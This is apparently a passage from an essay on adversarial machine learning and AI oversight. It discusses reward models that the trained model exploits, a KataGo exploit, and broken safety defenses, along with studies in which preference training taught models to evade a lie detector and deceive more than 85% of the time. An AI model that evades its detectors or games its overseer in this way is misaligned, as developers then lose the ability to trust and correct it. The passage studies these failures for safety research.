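A more capable overseer might be harder to exploit. Gleave and his colleagues tested whether skill brings robustness by attacking KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. They expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since these programs are built to withstand opponents. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Letting KataGo think longer helped but didn't solve the problem. KataGo is already strongly superhuman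 when it examines 2,048 positions per move, but a later version of the opponent won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million.

The Go result shows that a strong network can have weaknesses that are easy to exploit. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training would find such weaknesses in an overseer, because people built the Go opponent to find them and let it practise against its target. Gleave answers that training against a reward model gives the main model the same kind of practice.

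He doesn't think every use of a helper model is equally risky. In his estimate, the risk is high when the helper's score trains the main model, lower when the main model only imitates examples, and low to medium when developers use the helper just to check a finished model. But a check can turn into a training signal. Developers who have spent a great deal on a model will probably adjust it and try again if it fails one test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test wrongly passes a bad model 10% of the time, and that every adjustment leaves the model bad. After ten independent tries, the chance that it has passed at least once is

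1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The main objection to Gleave's argument is that developers can keep collecting human ratings during training. If the main model starts to exploit the reward model, people see the bad answers and rate them poorly, and the reward model improves. It only has to be right about the answers the main model is currently giving. On this view, a weak reward model requires extra human effort but doesn't make the final model unsafe. Gleave accepts that this correction is an advantage, but he worries that the main model may exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to fool the people too. The disagreement is partly about whether people can recognize bad answers, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a subtle flaw in a long piece of research.

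*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from FAR.AI, later tested whether using a lie detector when labeling training data makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. The experiments used about 65,000 examples that paired truthful answers with deceptive ones. Training with GRPO, which rewards the model for its own new answers, could produce models that evaded the detector and deceived more than 85% of the time. But the same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies or the penalty for drifting from the starting model was large enough. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

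Cundy and Gleave showed that training can teach a model to evade its overseer without any human adversary, but this doesn't always happen, and it depends a good deal on the settings. A follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), found that larger models evaded the detector less. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for models of one billion parameters to 14% for models of 405 billion. The method was sensitive to differences between the text used to train the detector and the text it had to judge, which could push false alarms to impractical levels. A 99% detection rate on familiar text is therefore a fairly generous assumption.

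### Whether the skill carries over

The best evidence that experience with classifiers helps people judge other safety claims is that researchers with that experience found errors in them. Leo Schwinn re-evaluated circuit breakers, Florian Tramèr and Javier Rando helped to re-evaluate RMU, and Carlini helped to re-evaluate TAR. Carlini told The Cognitive Revolution that the lessons of adversarial examples went into that work, but many of the techniques were very different. He had an advisory role, and the students who ran the experiments had to work hard to make the attacks succeed.

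The evidence fits the view that the habits of testing defenses transfer to other safety claims and knowledge of particular broken defenses does not, but it has a selection problem. Robustness researchers are the most inclined to retest other people's defenses, so they would find most of the errors even if they were no better at it than anyone else. Deeb and Roger's unlearning test, probably the most informative one, holds back some of the facts, which is ordinary good practice in machine learning and may not have come from studying broken defenses.

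Pessimism is also easy to mistake for judgment. When Tramèr and colleagues retested thirteen defenses in 2020, a person who said "broken" without reading any of the papers would have been right about all thirteen. Judging well means doubting false claims and accepting true ones, and a field in which nearly every claim fails tests only the first ability. A reviewer who rejects all of twenty claims is right 90% of the time if eighteen are false, but only 50% of the time if ten are.

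Experienced attackers have shown some ability to accept true claims, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did with adversarial training in 2018. It is less clear how well they predict results before testing. Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, and then broke it. Their testing was good enough to correct their expectation, but the error suggests that experience may not be enough to judge a defense by reading about it.

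The strongest evidence against transfer is that experienced attackers have built defenses that were later broken. David Wagner, Carlini's co-author on the early classifier attacks, wrote StruQ with Chawin Sitawarin and others. It was broken in the twelve-defense study, which Sitawarin helped run. Maksym Andriushchenko and Zico Kolter, a co-author of the GCG attack, both worked on circuit breakers, which were also broken.

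These failures suggest that experience, though it may still be useful, doesn't let designers foresee how their own defenses will fail. They have to stop testing at some point, and they tend to test the weaknesses they already thought of while designing. Sitawarin's case fits this, since he helped build a defense and later helped show that a stronger attack beat it. Robustness researchers recommend having an outsider attack the defense by any method they choose, which doesn't depend on the designers having good judgment.

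It also matters what the designers claimed. A defense can fail without its designers having judged badly, if they said what it was for and how far they had tested it. The teams behind CaMeL and circuit breakers both had plenty of experience. CaMeL's designers were open about what their system doesn't stop, and their narrower claim has survived so far, while the circuit breakers team called its defense "attack-agnostic", a claim that has not held up.

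A controlled study could settle more of this. It would give the same set of safety claims, about half of them true, to experienced attackers and to equally able researchers without that experience. Each person would estimate the chance that each claim would survive, first from the paper alone and then after a fixed number of hours with the code. Organizers would need to know which claims were true, perhaps by planting flaws in some systems, much as Deeb and Roger hid birthdays in a model to check their own test. None of the re-evaluations described here made such a comparison, so they can't separate the effects of skill, pessimism, and effort.

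Alignment researchers have acted as if the skill transfers anyway. Nicholas Carlini's profile page at MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, lists him in Anthropic's stream with a focus that includes scheming and deception as well as red-teaming. The listing is evidence that people expect his experience to help, but it is too early to say how much it has.

### Where the habit fits poorly

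In the slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) separated three things researchers might want to improve: general robustness, robustness to the worst possible attack, and robustness to practical attacks. Each needs a different test, and people trained on worst-case attacks may choose the wrong one.

Claims about a model's usual behavior are the clearest case in which skill at finding the worst input doesn't help. Suppose a company says that its model puts an unsupported statement into at most 2% of summaries of ordinary medical notes. One bizarre note that confuses the model doesn't refute this. The right test is a random sample of ordinary notes. If 20 summaries out of 1,000 contain an error, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 3%, and a cleverer attacker can't improve that estimate. Some habits from testing defenses still help, such as asking whether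 the developer had seen the notes before and whether they resemble the ones doctors write.

Carlini's argument about chance also applies only when an adversary fails. Failure may show that accidents are unlikely, but a successful attack tells us very little about how often accidents happen. Image classifiers worked well for years on ordinary photographs while attackers could fool them at will. In Vienna, Carlini said that making a classifier label a cat as guacamole was not a real threat.

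The habit also has trouble with claims that don't define success. Carlini asked the Vienna audience what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise, and said he didn't know how to write one. Claims that a model is "honest" or "shares our values" are vaguer still. An attacker can produce an unpleasant conversation and call the claim broken, the developer can reply that the model was playing a part, and neither can show the other to be wrong. Attacking harder doesn't help until someone defines failure, and a claim narrow enough for that will usually leave out much of what people meant by the original claim.

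A more practical complaint is that strict standards can lead people to discard safeguards that do some good. Carlini (2024), in *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, observed that after a decade of research the field had had little practical impact, and the largest models used neither adversarial training nor randomized smoothing. He put much of the blame on attacks that work in academic settings. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, compared the field to cryptanalysis in the 1990s. It argued that complex mathematical attacks make good papers, but attackers are more likely to get in through insecure software. A company that spends its whole security budget on worst-case robustness may therefore leave itself open to simpler attacks.

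The value of an imperfect safeguard depends on who it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 casual users and 10 determined attackers want a model to do something harmful, and that a filter stops 95% of the casual users and none of the attackers. If each success does the same harm, as with insults, the filter cuts total harm by 94%, from 1,010 units to 60. If each determined attacker would do a thousand times as much harm as a casual user, as might be true of a weapon, it cuts total harm by only about 9%, from 11,000 units to 10,050. The filter would fail an adaptive test in both cases, but the failure should alarm the developer only in the second.

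Defenders of imperfect safeguards are right that most misuse is casual and that attackers often give up, but robustness researchers are also right that people tend to rely on a safeguard once they have it. For example, a company that believes its filter stops prompt injection may let its model send money, in which case the filter has made things worse. The harm comes from the false claim about the filter, so the company can keep the filter if it states accurately what it does.

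Gleave sets a fairly low bar, counting adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. He would tolerate attackers who regularly trick a system into giving them 10% more in a trade. In one of his examples, stickers on road signs make a self-driving car circle the block, because its reward model wrongly gives three points for circling and one for arriving. But the model also subtracts ten points for a crash, so although it is easy to fool, the worst result is an annoying journey.

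Even with that bar, he put the chance of solving the problem before AI transforms the economy at 20%, and the chance that nobody ever solves it at 35%, calling both figures subjective. He therefore prefers training methods that still work when some models are exploitable. In one proposal for dealing with a flawed overseer, developers would train the main model for a while, use human ratings to correct the overseer, and then return the main model to its earlier state and train it again with the corrected overseer. The main model would keep nothing it had learned by exploiting the old overseer, and the overseer would only have to avoid being exploited in the same way twice. Developers could also compare the two trained versions, since a large difference between them might reveal an exploit that nobody had noticed. The drawback is that they would have to repeat much of the training.
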